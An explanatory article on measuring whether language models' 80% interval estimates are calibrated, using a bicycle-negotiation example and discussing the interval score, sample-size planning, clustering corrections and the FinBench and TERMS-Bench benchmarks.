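# Testing whether language-model adversaries' 80% intervals are calibrated

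## What a calibrated 80% interval is

An interval estimate is a pair of bounds for an unknown number, together with a probability that the number lies between them. Forecasters use intervals because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain they are. A large language model can produce them too, for example by giving a range that it is 80% sure contains a town's population. A model's 80% intervals are calibrated if about 80% of them contain the true value. To check this, a tester collects many intervals, looks up the true values and counts how many of the intervals contain them.

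The same test applies to a model that plays an adversary, which tries to work out something that another party keeps from it. A negotiating model may try to estimate the other side's price limit, and a model attacking someone's privacy may try to recover a figure that its owner has disguised. There seems to be no large published test of the 80% intervals that models state in such roles. Most of the evidence on language models comes from ordinary estimation and forecasting questions. The theory in this section is older, and statisticians and meteorologists developed it for human forecasters and weather models, with no adversary involved.

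### The seller's secret minimum

Suppose a language model negotiates for the buyer of a second-hand bicycle. The seller has a minimum price, which she keeps to herself. This minimum is the hidden quantity, a number that the tester knows but the model does not, so the tester can score the model's estimates of it. Before the model makes an offer, the tester asks it for a range that it is 80% sure contains the seller's minimum, and it answers "64 to 96 dollars". This range is the stated interval, and 80% is the nominal level.

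One answer is little evidence of calibration. If the seller's minimum turns out to be 97 dollars, the interval has missed, but a model that is 80% sure should miss one time in five. So the tester repeats the exercise with many sellers and computes the coverage, which is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of language models on forecasting questions, defines coverage this way and counts a true value equal to either bound as inside the interval. Intervals are calibrated when coverage equals the nominal level over enough cases for luck to even out. If coverage is lower, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident, which psychologists call overprecision. If coverage is higher, the intervals are too wide and the model is underconfident.

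All three results occur in practice, though none of the following cases involves a language model or an adversary. In 1969 Alpert and Raiffa reported on people whose 50% ranges contained the true value only about a third of the time. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) reprints the passage, including their warning that telling people to widen their ranges is not enough, because the error varies so much between questions and between people.

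Weather forecasters did far better in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). Two experienced forecasters in Denver gave 50% and 75% intervals for the day's high and low temperatures, and the intervals contained the actual temperature at rates very close to those stated. Two of their colleagues instead assigned probabilities to intervals of a fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and their probabilities were considerably too high on average. How one asks for the interval evidently matters, even with experts, although four forecasters are too few to separate the effect of the format from differences between the forecasters.

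Underconfidence, where 80% intervals contain more than 80% of outcomes, is less familiar than overconfidence. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, examined two statistical models that forecast influenza one week ahead during the 2016/2017 season. One model's 80% intervals covered 88% of the observations, and the other's covered all of them.

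### Ten per cent on each side

Several different intervals can be 80% intervals for the same quantity. Suppose that, as far as anyone on the buyer's side can know, the seller's minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 100 dollars. Then the intervals 64 to 96, 60 to 92, and 68 to 100 each have an 80% chance of containing it, and all three are 32 dollars wide.

The usual convention is to ask for the central interval, which leaves equal probability on each side. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile, the value that the hidden quantity has a 10% chance of falling below, to the 90% quantile, which it has a 90% chance of falling below. For the seller these are 64 and 96, each a tenth of the way in from one end of the 40-dollar range. In Murphy and Winkler's temperature example, 72 to 74 degrees is a central 50% interval if the forecaster puts a quarter of the probability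 below 72 and a quarter above 74. An interval with 20% below it and 30% above it also has a 50% chance of containing the true value, but it is not central.

Choosing the shortest interval that reaches 80% does not give a unique answer in the seller's case, because every 32-dollar interval between 60 and 100 qualifies. In lopsided cases, the shortest interval differs from the central one. If most sellers have minimums close to 60 and a few have much higher ones, the shortest 80% interval starts at 60 and leaves the remaining 20% above it. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, found that for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no scoring formula makes stating one's shortest interval always the best policy. Such formulas do exist for the central interval. A tester who plans to score the answers should therefore ask explicitly for the 10% and 90% quantiles,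 not just for "a range you are 80% sure of".

The 80% expresses what Murphy and Winkler call the forecaster's "degree of belief" that one particular number will fall inside the interval. They call this kind of interval a credible interval. In a classical confidence interval, the 80% describes the formula that a statistician applies to a sample. Over repeated samples, 80% of the intervals the formula yields would contain the fixed true value, but it does not follow that the one interval in hand has an 80% chance of containing that value.

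Researchers still disagree about how much one may read into a confidence interval. Morey and colleagues argued in 2016 that it is a fallacy to place confidence in them at all. Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, replies that their misgivings go away once one says precisely what the interval is for, because a single best choice then emerges. The dispute matters here mostly as a warning about terminology. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models answering estimation questions, uses "confidence interval" for the ranges that the models state. This is harmless as long as readers don't assume that the classical guarantee applies. The buyer's model has no repeated samples of the seller and no formula with a proof behind it; it produces two numbers from the text of a conversation. The tester scores those bounds, so the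 test doesn't depend on whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense.

### What coverage misses

Coverage is easy to compute but also easy to game. Suppose a model answers "0 to 1,000 dollars" for eight sellers out of ten and "1 to 2 dollars" for the other two. The wide range always contains the seller's minimum and the narrow one never does, so coverage is exactly 80%, but the buyer has learned nothing about any seller. For 100% intervals, wide ranges alone are enough. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage.

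These answers lack sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, and calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. A tester can therefore measure sharpness before knowing any true values. The paper proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the forecaster with the narrowest intervals among those whose intervals are calibrated. An earlier conference paper by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, also sets a minimum standard, calling a method sharp if its intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive forecast, such as one that repeats the historical climate.

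Even without trickery, two forecasters can both be calibrated while one gives more informative intervals. Gneiting and his co-authors simulated 10,000 forecasts in which each day's outcome varied around a daily signal. An ideal forecaster saw the signal and gave the right distribution around it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the signal and gave the same long-run distribution every day. Both passed the standard calibration check. With the simulation's numbers, the climatological forecaster's central 80% intervals would be about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's and the same every day.

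In the bicycle example, suppose sellers' minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100, and each seller lets slip a clue that narrows hers to one of four bands: 60 to 70, 70 to 80, 80 to 90 or 90 to 100. A model that ignores the clue and always answers "64 to 96" is calibrated. A model that uses the clue can answer "61 to 69" for one seller and "81 to 89" for another. Its coverage is also 80%, but its intervals are a quarter as wide. Coverage therefore doesn't show whether an adversary has extracted anything from the conversation, because it is the same for both models.

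The simulation also included a forecaster, devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, whose every forecast was wrong. Its forecast was too high on a third of days, too low on another third, and centred correctly but spread too wide on the rest. Its central 80% intervals, calculated from the published set-up, have coverage of about 75% on the days when the forecast was off-centre and about 90% on the days when it was too wide, which averages to 79.8%. An adversary could go wrong this way, with ranges too narrow for one kind of seller and too wide for another, and its overall coverage would look excellent. Coverage is therefore worth breaking down by type of case wherever there are enough cases.

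### The interval score

The standard remedy is to give each stated interval a mark that depends on both its width and its misses. Brehmer and Gneiting credit the usual formula to Robert Winkler's work of 1972, and they credit Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with noting that one can build scores for central intervals out of scores for single quantiles. The formula goes by the name of the interval score or the Winkler score, and lower is better. Write l and u for the lower and upper bounds, y for the true value, and α for the probability that the interval is supposed to leave out, which is 0.2 at the 80% level. Then

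score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero when y lies inside the interval. With α = 0.2 the multiplier is 10, so a miss adds ten points to the score for every dollar between the truth and the nearer bound. If the interval is $64 to $96 and the seller's minimum is $80, or any other value in that range, the score is the width, 32. If the minimum is $61, the score is 32 plus 30, or 62. The penalty for a miss is larger at higher confidence levels, with a multiplier of 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval.

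A multiplier of ten is the only value that makes the 10% and 90% quantiles the best possible answer. Raising the lower bound by one cent narrows the interval by a cent, which always saves one cent's worth of points. It also adds ten cents' worth of penalty if the seller's minimum lies below the bound. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score while the chance that the minimum lies below it is less than one in ten, and worsens the score once that chance is greater. This makes the 10% quantile the best lower bound, and by the same reasoning the 90% quantile is the best upper bound.

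In symbols, let Y be the hidden quantity and F(x) the probability that Y is at most x. The expected score is

E[score] = (u − l) + (2/α) E[max(l − Y, 0)] + (2/α) E[max(Y − u, 0)]

For a continuous distribution, the slope of the expected interval score is −1 + (2/α)F(l) with respect to l and 1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)) with respect to u. Setting both to zero gives F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2, so for α = 0.2 the bounds are the 10th and 90th percentiles. Because F never decreases, neither slope falls as its bound increases, so this point is a minimum.

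Statisticians call this score proper because a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting what it believes. The eight-and-two trick scores much worse than honest reporting. If sellers' minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a model that uses the trick with "0 to 1,000" and "1 to 2" averages about 956 points, while an honest model that reports "64 to 96" averages 36.

An honest interval can still come from a wrong belief. Suppose the buyer believes the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 90, when the real range is 60 to 100. Its honest central 80% interval is 72 to 88. The buyer would expect an average score of 18 points, but the actual average will be 52, with coverage of 40%. The formula removes the incentive to misreport, so the score reflects the quality of the estimate.

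### Three intervals for the same seller

We can compare three answers the buyer's model might give about the earlier seller, whose minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 100.

| Stated interval | Width | Coverage | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 96 | 32 | 80% | 4 | 36 |
| 76 to 84 | 8 | 20% | 64 | 72 |
| 32 to 128 | 96 | 100% | 0 | 96 |

With 64 to 96, the minimum falls below 64 one time in ten and is then 2 dollars too low on average, so the lower side adds a penalty of 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 points. The upper side adds another 2. With 76 to 84, the minimum falls below 76 four times in ten and is then 8 dollars too low on average, so each side adds 0.4 × 10 × 8 = 32 points. The widest interval never misses, so its score equals its width.

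The lopsided interval 60 to 92 also has 80% coverage and is also 32 dollars wide, but it scores 40 because its misses all lie on one side and run up to 8 dollars. The score therefore distinguishes the central interval from others with the same coverage and width. The full range, 60 to 100, also scores 40, and so does 68 to 92, which covers only 60% of sellers. An interval that is somewhat too wide can thus get the same score as one that is somewhat too narrow, and a tester who sees only the score cannot tell which fault is present, so any table of results should report coverage next to the score.

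Reporting coverage and average width without the score is a weaker substitute. A model could state 60 to 100 for eight sellers in ten and the single point 80 for the other two. Its coverage would be 80% and its average width 32, the same as the honest model's. But it would score 52 to the honest model's 36, because its point answers miss by 10 dollars on average. The model that uses the sellers' clues gives 8-dollar intervals that move from band to band, and it scores 9. The fixed interval 76 to 84 is just as narrow but scores 72.

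Coverage and score can also rank two forecasters in opposite orders. In the influenza comparison by Bracher and colleagues, one model's 80% intervals covered 88% of observations and another's covered 100%. The first model's coverage was closer to 80%, but it scored worse because its intervals were similar in width to the other model's and its misses incurred larger penalties.

Scores are comparable only between forecasters using the same nominal level. For the seller's minimum, a perfect 50% interval has an expected score of 30, a perfect 80% interval 36 and a perfect 90% interval 38, so a model that could choose its own level could improve its score by choosing a low one. The score is also in the units of the hidden quantity. Brehmer and Gneiting show that multiplying every number by some factor multiplies the score by the same factor, so if the bicycle is priced in cents, 36 becomes 3,600.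 An average of the scores for a bicycle and a house would depend almost entirely on the house, which is why Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the bounds and of the truth before scoring.

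## How many intervals a test needs: the FinBench pilot

The coverage figures for the bicycle seller were exact because the example fixed the spread of sellers' minimums. A tester with a real model has only a count of hits and misses, which depends heavily on luck when there are few intervals. FinBench, a recent financial benchmark, is designed to collect 80% intervals and grade them with the interval score, but its published pilot is far too small to show whether any model is calibrated.

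*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) tests language models as forecasters of share prices. The test has no adversary, because the answer lies in the future and nobody is hiding it from the model. For each stock, the model gives a probability that the price will rise and an 80% interval for the return between the forecast and 3:55 p.m. New York time. The return is the logarithm of the later price divided by the earlier one, so a rise of 1% is about 0.01. The model makes forecasts at 9:30 a.m., 12:30 p.m. and 3:30 p.m., and the prompt may contain only prices and news time-stamped no later than the forecast.

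The time limit matters because a single leaked closing price would let a model give intervals that are both narrow and correct. However, the limit only controls what is in the prompt. If a model was trained after the test date, its training data may include the prices, so repeating the test on old dates with a newer model requires another safeguard.

### Coverage figures that three forecasts cannot produce

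The pilot covers one trading day, 15 January 2025, and three stocks: Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Six models made 33 forecasts between them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini made nine each, Llama 3.1 70B made six, and the other three models made three each.

The results table gives every model a coverage between 0.81 and 0.83 for the morning forecasts, with three forecasts per model. But with three intervals, the share of hits can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The whole-day table has the same problem. It gives GPT-4o 0.83 and GPT-4o Mini 0.82 over nine forecasts, but seven hits would be 0.78 and eight would be 0.89. Llama 3.1 70B's 0.83 over six forecasts could be five hits, but its morning figure is also 0.83 and comes from only three forecasts.

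The paper gives formulas for its other main measures but doesn't explain the coverage column. One of its charts plots coverage for every row of the data file, as if each forecast had its own coverage. A single interval either contains the outcome or doesn't, so a value like 0.83 must come from some other calculation, perhaps a model-based estimate. Until the authors publish that calculation, these numbers shouldn't be read as coverage in the sense used here.

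The interval scores also look odd. GPT-4o averages 0.042 both in the morning, when the forecast spans almost six and a half hours, and at 3:30 p.m., when it spans 25 minutes. If price moves grow roughly with the square root of time, a good interval for the last 25 minutes would be about a quarter as wide as the morning one. The model could have hardly adjusted its intervals to the time remaining, in which case the late ones should almost never miss. Or the late intervals could have been narrower, with some missing and incurring penalties, but the published averages aren't enough to tell which happened.

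Ghosh and Devarakonda call the table "not statistically conclusive" and present the pilot as a check that their software runs. That caution would be right even if the column were a plain count, because a calibrated model gets three hits out of three only 51% of the time, and a badly overconfident model, whose 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time, still gets three out of three 12.5% of the time.

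### From a count of hits to a verdict

If each interval has the same chance of containing the truth, and one hit doesn't make another more likely, the number of hits follows the binomial distribution. Factory inspectors rely on the same distribution when they ask whether a production line makes too many faulty items, as NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* sets out. Here the faulty items are the misses, and the line should produce 20% of them. For a calibrated model with n intervals, the chance of exactly h hits is

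P(h) = [n! / (h!(n − h)!)] × 0.8^h × 0.2^(n − h)

The standard error of observed coverage, its typical distance from 80%, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) for n intervals. This is 8 percentage points with 25 intervals, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many intervals.

A tester therefore can't demand exactly 80%. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) examines this demand for human experts, whose hit rates are often compared directly with their stated confidence. In one of the paper's data sets, 58 experts on the Great Barrier Reef answered 13 questions each, so a score of exactly 80% was impossible because it would require 10.4 hits. More questions give better evidence but make an exact match less likely. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 30% chance of exactly 8 hits in 10, but only a 10% chance of exactly 80 in 100.

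The standard procedure, as *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) describes it, is to compute a 95% range for the true coverage and see whether it includes the target. This is a classical confidence interval for the model's coverage, separate from the 80% intervals that the model states. A good formula for it is the Wilson range. With h hits in n intervals, and z = 1.96 for 95%, its two ends are

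(h + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(h(n − h)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

Suppose a model's 80% intervals contain the seller's minimum in 66 cases out of 100. The middle of the range is 67.9 / 103.8, or 65.4%, and the half-width is 9.1 points, so the range runs from about 56% to 75%. Because this range excludes 80%, the tester can reject calibration. The binomial formula leads to the same conclusion, since a calibrated model would score 66 or fewer hits in less than one in a thousand such tests.

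The Wilson range includes 80% if there are 17 to 23 hits out of 25, 73 to 87 out of 100, or 305 to 335 out of 400. With only three intervals, the range is nearly useless, running from 44% to 100% for three hits and from 21% to 94% for two.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the observed share itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model evaluations, on the assumption that they contain many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, disagree for small tests. In their simulations, with a known true success rate, the simple 95% range contained that rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and did worse with fewer, while the Wilson range remained reliable even in the smallest tests. The simple formula also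 fails when a model gets every question right, since three hits out of three would give 100% plus or minus zero. Bowyer and colleagues' argument is stronger for tests of adversaries, which are likely to be small because each case may need a whole conversation. The free SciPy library already includes the Wilson range.

If all 100 intervals contain the true value, the Wilson range for their coverage is 96% to 100%, so they are too wide for 80% intervals. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* points out that the count can't show how much too wide they are.

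### Sixty-three intervals or five hundred

A test with few intervals will often let an overconfident model pass. With 25 intervals and a true coverage of 65%, the Wilson range excludes 80% only slightly more than half the time. A test's power is its chance of detecting a fault of a given size. Testers often aim for a power of 80%, which is unrelated to the 80% level of the intervals.

NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula for planning such a test. For a true coverage p that differs from 0.8 by d, a power of 80% and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of intervals needed is about

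N = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / d]²

For a true coverage of 65%, the sum in the numerator is 1.185. Dividing by 0.15 and squaring gives 62.5, so 63 intervals are enough. For a true coverage of 75%, the distance is only 0.05, and the test needs 528 intervals. The formula approximates the binomial distribution, which counts whole hits, with a smooth curve. NIST repeats a recommendation to correct for this by adding 1/d intervals.

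| True coverage | Intervals needed | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 65% | 63 | 70 |
| 70% | 137 | 147 |
| 75% | 528 | 548 |
| 85% | 471 | 491 |
| 90% | 108 | 118 |

A small test is therefore enough to detect gross overconfidence. If an adversary's 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time, 20 independent cases will usually reveal it. Detecting small departures from 80% coverage takes many more intervals, and detecting small differences between models takes more still. If two models' true coverage were 81% and 83%, the lowest and highest figures in the FinBench table, telling them apart with 80% power would take about 5,800 intervals from each model, assuming each answered its own set of questions. Fewer intervals would be needed if both models answered the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this shared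 difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

Testing more models makes a false alarm more likely. If six calibrated models each face an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one fails is 26%. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes standard corrections for this. Chandrahas applies them to published scores for nine models on a multiple-choice test. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions.

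A model may pass a calibration test only because the test used too few intervals to detect poor calibration. Dharmarathne and colleagues think it is worse to certify a poorly calibrated expert than to fail a good one, so their equivalence test assumes that the expert is not calibrated. It rejects that assumption only if the data show that the true coverage is within a set margin of the target. They set the margin at 5 percentage points, so the true coverage of 80% intervals must be between 75% and 85%.

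The standard is hard to meet because even exactly 80 hits in 100 give a Wilson range from 71% to 87%, which extends past both ends of the permitted band. By a normal approximation, a perfectly calibrated model needs about 550 intervals to have an 80% chance of passing. Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that formal tests of this kind may be prohibitively expensive with human experts, who usually answer fewer than 20 such questions. Getting 550 answers from a language model is easy, but finding 550 separate cases with known true values is harder.

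### Ten answers to one question

Asking the same question repeatedly produces more intervals, but they are not independent evidence. Suppose the tester writes 20 negotiation scenarios and asks the model for an interval 10 times in each, for a total of 200 intervals. If the model has misread one seller, most of its ten intervals for her will probably miss together.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in hits and misses that comes from differences between scenarios. With B answers per scenario, the variance of the observed coverage is multiplied by 1 + ρ(B − 1), called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) applies this correction from survey statistics to language models. For a correlation of 0.5 and 10 answers, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 200 intervals therefore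 give about as much information as 200 / 5.5 ≈ 36 independent ones, and the standard error at 80% coverage is 6.6 percentage points instead of 2.8.

The correction can change the test's result. Suppose 146 of the 200 intervals are hits, a coverage of 73%. If the 200 intervals are treated as independent, the Wilson range is 66% to 79%, which excludes 80%. If they are treated as equivalent to 36 independent intervals, the range widens to 57% to 85% and includes 80%. Anglin recommends a further correction for having few clusters (here, scenarios), which reduces 36 to about 32. In her simulations with about 30 texts per person, a true rate of 90% and a correlation near 0.1, uncorrected 95% ranges contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

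Adding repeats within each scenario soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 scenarios provide at most as much information as 40 independent intervals, however many times the tester asks in each. Spreading the same 200 questions over 40 scenarios, with five answers each, raises the equivalent number of independent intervals from 36 to 67. Using 200 scenarios with one answer each raises it to the full 200. Repeats do help average out the randomness in a model's answers to a given case. In Miller's example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

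The tester has to estimate the correlation from the data, and 20 scenarios are too few to do that precisely. Another approach is to resample whole scenarios, all ten answers at a time, and see how much the coverage varies between resamples. Chandrahas's library does this. But Anglin found that the resulting ranges are too narrow when each cluster contributes many answers, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, a related correction that Miller recommends, also fail in small samples. A cautious tester can instead treat each scenario as one observation, which gives 20 intervals.

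Forecasts can also be clustered without repetition. GPT-4o's nine forecasts in the FinBench pilot concern three technology stocks, and for each stock the three returns end at the same closing price, so news at 3:50 p.m. could turn several hits into misses at once. Adding models doesn't add outcomes, so the 33 forecasts depend on nine returns from one day. If an adversary in a negotiation gives an interval for the same seller after every round, those intervals are linked in the same way.

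Even a very large test may need the correction. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o for the 10% and 90% quantiles of next month's return, again as an ordinary forecaster. They drew 100 months from 1926 to 2023 and 100 stocks for each month, and showed the model only past returns, without company names, so that it couldn't recall the outcome. On the 9,959 cases that remained after data checks, the model's 80% intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time. Intervals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have contained it 79.0% of the time.

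If all these cases were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 points, and chance could not plausibly explain the shortfall of 3.1 points. But stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the hits within a month are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.05, the shortfall would still be clear. With 0.15, the 9,959 intervals would give only as much information as about 630 independent ones, and chance could just about explain the shortfall. The study still establishes that the model was far less overconfident than the finance executives Chen and colleagues compare it with, whose 80% intervals for the stock market contained the outcome 36% of the time in an earlier survey.

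### Misses below and misses above

In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) call a central 80% interval calibrated only if the truth falls below it 10% of the time and above it 10% of the time. A tester should therefore count the misses on each side separately.

The two counts help to identify what has gone wrong. In the earlier example, where sellers' minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100 dollars, the interval "66 to 94" has 70% coverage, with 15% of minimums below it and 15% above. It is too narrow and should extend two dollars further at each end. The interval "72 to 104" also has 70% coverage, but all its misses are sellers with minimums below 72. It is already the right width and should move down by eight dollars. Widening it would raise the coverage but leave the buyer's model overestimating what sellers will insist on.

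Intervals can have perfect coverage and still miss mostly on one side. A calibrated model's misses are equally likely to fall on either side, so if 20 of 100 intervals miss, the probability of a split of 18 to 2 or worse, in either direction, is about 0.04%. A tester who sees such a split can conclude that the intervals are too high or too low. A split of 15 to 5 or worse has a probability of 4%, so it is only weak evidence. The clustering correction applies to these probabilities too, since repeated answers about one seller will tend to miss on the same side.

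An excess of outcomes on one side of the interval shows that the bounds are in the wrong place, but the model's best guess can be wrong in the opposite direction. In the stock study by Chen and colleagues, 12.7% of returns were above the upper bound and 10.4% were below the lower one, so the upper bound was too low. Yet the model's average best guess was a monthly return of 2.2%, about twice the actual average. A tester who asks for both a best guess and an interval should check them separately.

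### Refusals and malformed intervals

Some answers contain no usable interval. A model may refuse, give only one bound, or state a lower bound above the upper one. FinBench requires a probability and an interval in a fixed format, but the paper gives no rule for answers that break it. How the tester counts these answers can decide the result. Suppose a model faces 100 sellers, refuses to answer for 10 of them and gets 72 hits on the other 90. Its coverage is 80% if the tester leaves out the refusals and 72% if the tester counts them as misses. In the second case, 72 hits out of 100 are just too few for the Wilson range to include 80%.

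Leaving refusals out describes calibration more accurately, because a model that refuses has given no 80% interval to check. But it also makes a model look better calibrated if it refuses mainly when the case is hard. It is therefore sensible to report coverage over the valid intervals, the number of refusals, and coverage with every refusal counted as a miss. If the two coverage figures lead to different verdicts, the test is inconclusive.

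The tester needs to set a rule for malformed answers before seeing any results, such as retrying once with the same prompt and then counting failures separately. Swapping reversed bounds without reporting it, or guessing that a model meant thousands of dollars, lets the tester repair the answers that would otherwise look bad. Absurdly wide intervals and zero-width intervals count as valid answers, and the interval score can grade them. If a model refuses to answer, the tester can score the range that general knowledge of sellers would give, which is 64 to 96 dollars in the bicycle example, because a buyer whose model refuses still has that knowledge.

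## Estimating the other side's limit in a negotiation: TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench, a negotiation benchmark from May 2026, has language models bargain over a price and estimate the other side's limit as they go. This makes the models adversaries, and their task is much closer to the bicycle buyer's than FinBench's, in which models forecast prices that nobody was hiding. But TERMS-Bench collects each estimate as a single number, so it can't show whether the models' 80% intervals would be calibrated.

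### A seller that follows fixed rules

In many negotiation tests, two language models bargain with each other, and a good result may come from one model's skill or from the other's weakness. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one side with a program that follows fixed rules. The program has a reservation value, which is the lowest price it will accept as a seller or the highest price it will pay as a buyer. It also has a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The tested model sees none of these. Another language model, GPT-5.2, puts the program's moves into words but can't change them.

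Prices run from 0 to 100. In each round the tested model makes an offer, accepts the program's last price or ends the talks. Every model faces the same 1,800 negotiations, half of them as the buyer. In a third of the negotiations the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so no price suits both sides.

The program's prices give away information about its limit. After its opening price, a program that sells moves part of the way towards its minimum in each round:

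next price = last price − λ × (last price − minimum) + noise

λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose the minimum is 60, the opening price is 100, λ stays at 0.25 and there is no noise. The next two prices are 90 and 82.50, so the price drops by 10 and then by 7.50, three quarters as much. If each drop continues to be three quarters of the one before, the remaining drops will total 22.50 and the price will approach 60. A buyer could therefore work out the minimum from the first three prices.

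In the benchmark, noise blurs this pattern, and λ depends on the seller's urgency, its stance and how much the buyer has just conceded. Several minimums are compatible with the same prices, so a range describes the evidence better than a single figure. The seller never asks for less than its minimum, so the minimum can't be higher than any price the seller has offered. After an offer of 82.50, any interval that extends above 82.50 is wider than it needs to be.

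### One number for the hidden limit

With each move, the model reports its beliefs in a block that the counterpart never sees. It gives a probability for each of the three stances, but only one number for the reservation value. Zhang and colleagues score that number with a range-normalised error, the absolute error divided by the width of the allowed price range:

error = |estimate − true limit| / (highest allowed price − lowest allowed price)

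TERMS-Bench averages the belief error over all rounds with a valid estimate. Because the range is 100 price points wide, an error of 0.12 means the estimates are off by 12 points on average. The table lists the ten models for which the paper breaks down the belief errors. The surplus is the gap between the two sides' limits. The last two columns cover only negotiations in which a deal was possible.

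| Model | Error in the limit | Share of surplus captured | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.106 | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.112 | 60.1% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.117 | 63.9% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.118 | 66.0% | 98.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.120 | 59.7% | 97.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.121 | 52.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.125 | 61.8% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.125 | 60.4% | 98.2% |
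| GPT-5.4 | 0.126 | 53.1% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.215 | 18.9% | 52.2% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the models' errors are too close together to support a ranking. They span 0.020, and the 95% margins on the individual figures run from 0.007 to 0.018. The errors are also large for the task. The median surplus, the gap the two sides are bargaining over, is 24.6 points, and even the best models' estimates are off by more than two fifths of that. If limits were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that ignored the conversation and always answered 50 would have an error of 0.25. The benchmark's limits may be less spread out than that, which would make this error smaller.

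Zhang and colleagues found that every frontier model's combined belief error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, although one would expect the estimates to improve as more prices came in. The combined error averages the errors in estimating the other side's limit, urgency and stance, and stance contributes most to it, so the estimates of the limit could have improved even though the average did not. The later rounds also include only the negotiations that are still going, which may be the harder ones.

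Dividing by the price range makes large errors look small when the range is wide. Zhang and colleagues repeat the test with real products from an Amazon price history, where the allowed range covers a whole product category. The median width of that range is 1,694 dollars, while the median surplus is only 28.80 dollars. An estimate that is wrong by the entire surplus typically has an error of 0.246 in the original test and 0.013 in the Amazon version, although it is equally useless to the buyer in both. Range-normalised errors are therefore comparable only between tests with similar price ranges. Dividing by the surplus would fit the buyer's problem better, but it gives enormous errors when the two limits nearly coincide.

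A harder problem is that a single number can't reveal how uncertain the model was, however the tester analyzes it. The benchmark's belief format has no field for an interval, and its metrics and results tables don't include the coverage of the models' own beliefs. Suppose one buyer is 80% sure that a seller's minimum lies between 76 and 84, and another is 80% sure that it lies between 32 and 128. Both would naturally report 80, so their errors would be identical for every seller. The tester could use past errors to calculate how wide a range around the estimates must be to contain 80% of the true limits. But that range would describe the model's track record rather than its own uncertainty, and it would be equally wide for easy and hard sellers unless the tester grouped them by difficulty first.

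### Beliefs spread over six priority orders

Some negotiating systems keep a probability for each possible answer. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system with direct numerical estimates in six-party talks about a sports facility. All the agents used GPT-4.1. The mean squared error was 163 when the model directly stated how much the other parties valued each option, and 159 when a Bayesian procedure updated probabilities over candidate sets of preferences. Yet when every party made estimates, all six reached agreement in 32% of trials with the direct numbers and 62% with the Bayesian procedure. Similar average errors can therefore accompany very different agreement rates, though the probabilities may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods differ in several ways. The Bayesian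 procedure assumes that the parties speak truthfully, and it does not estimate their reservation values.

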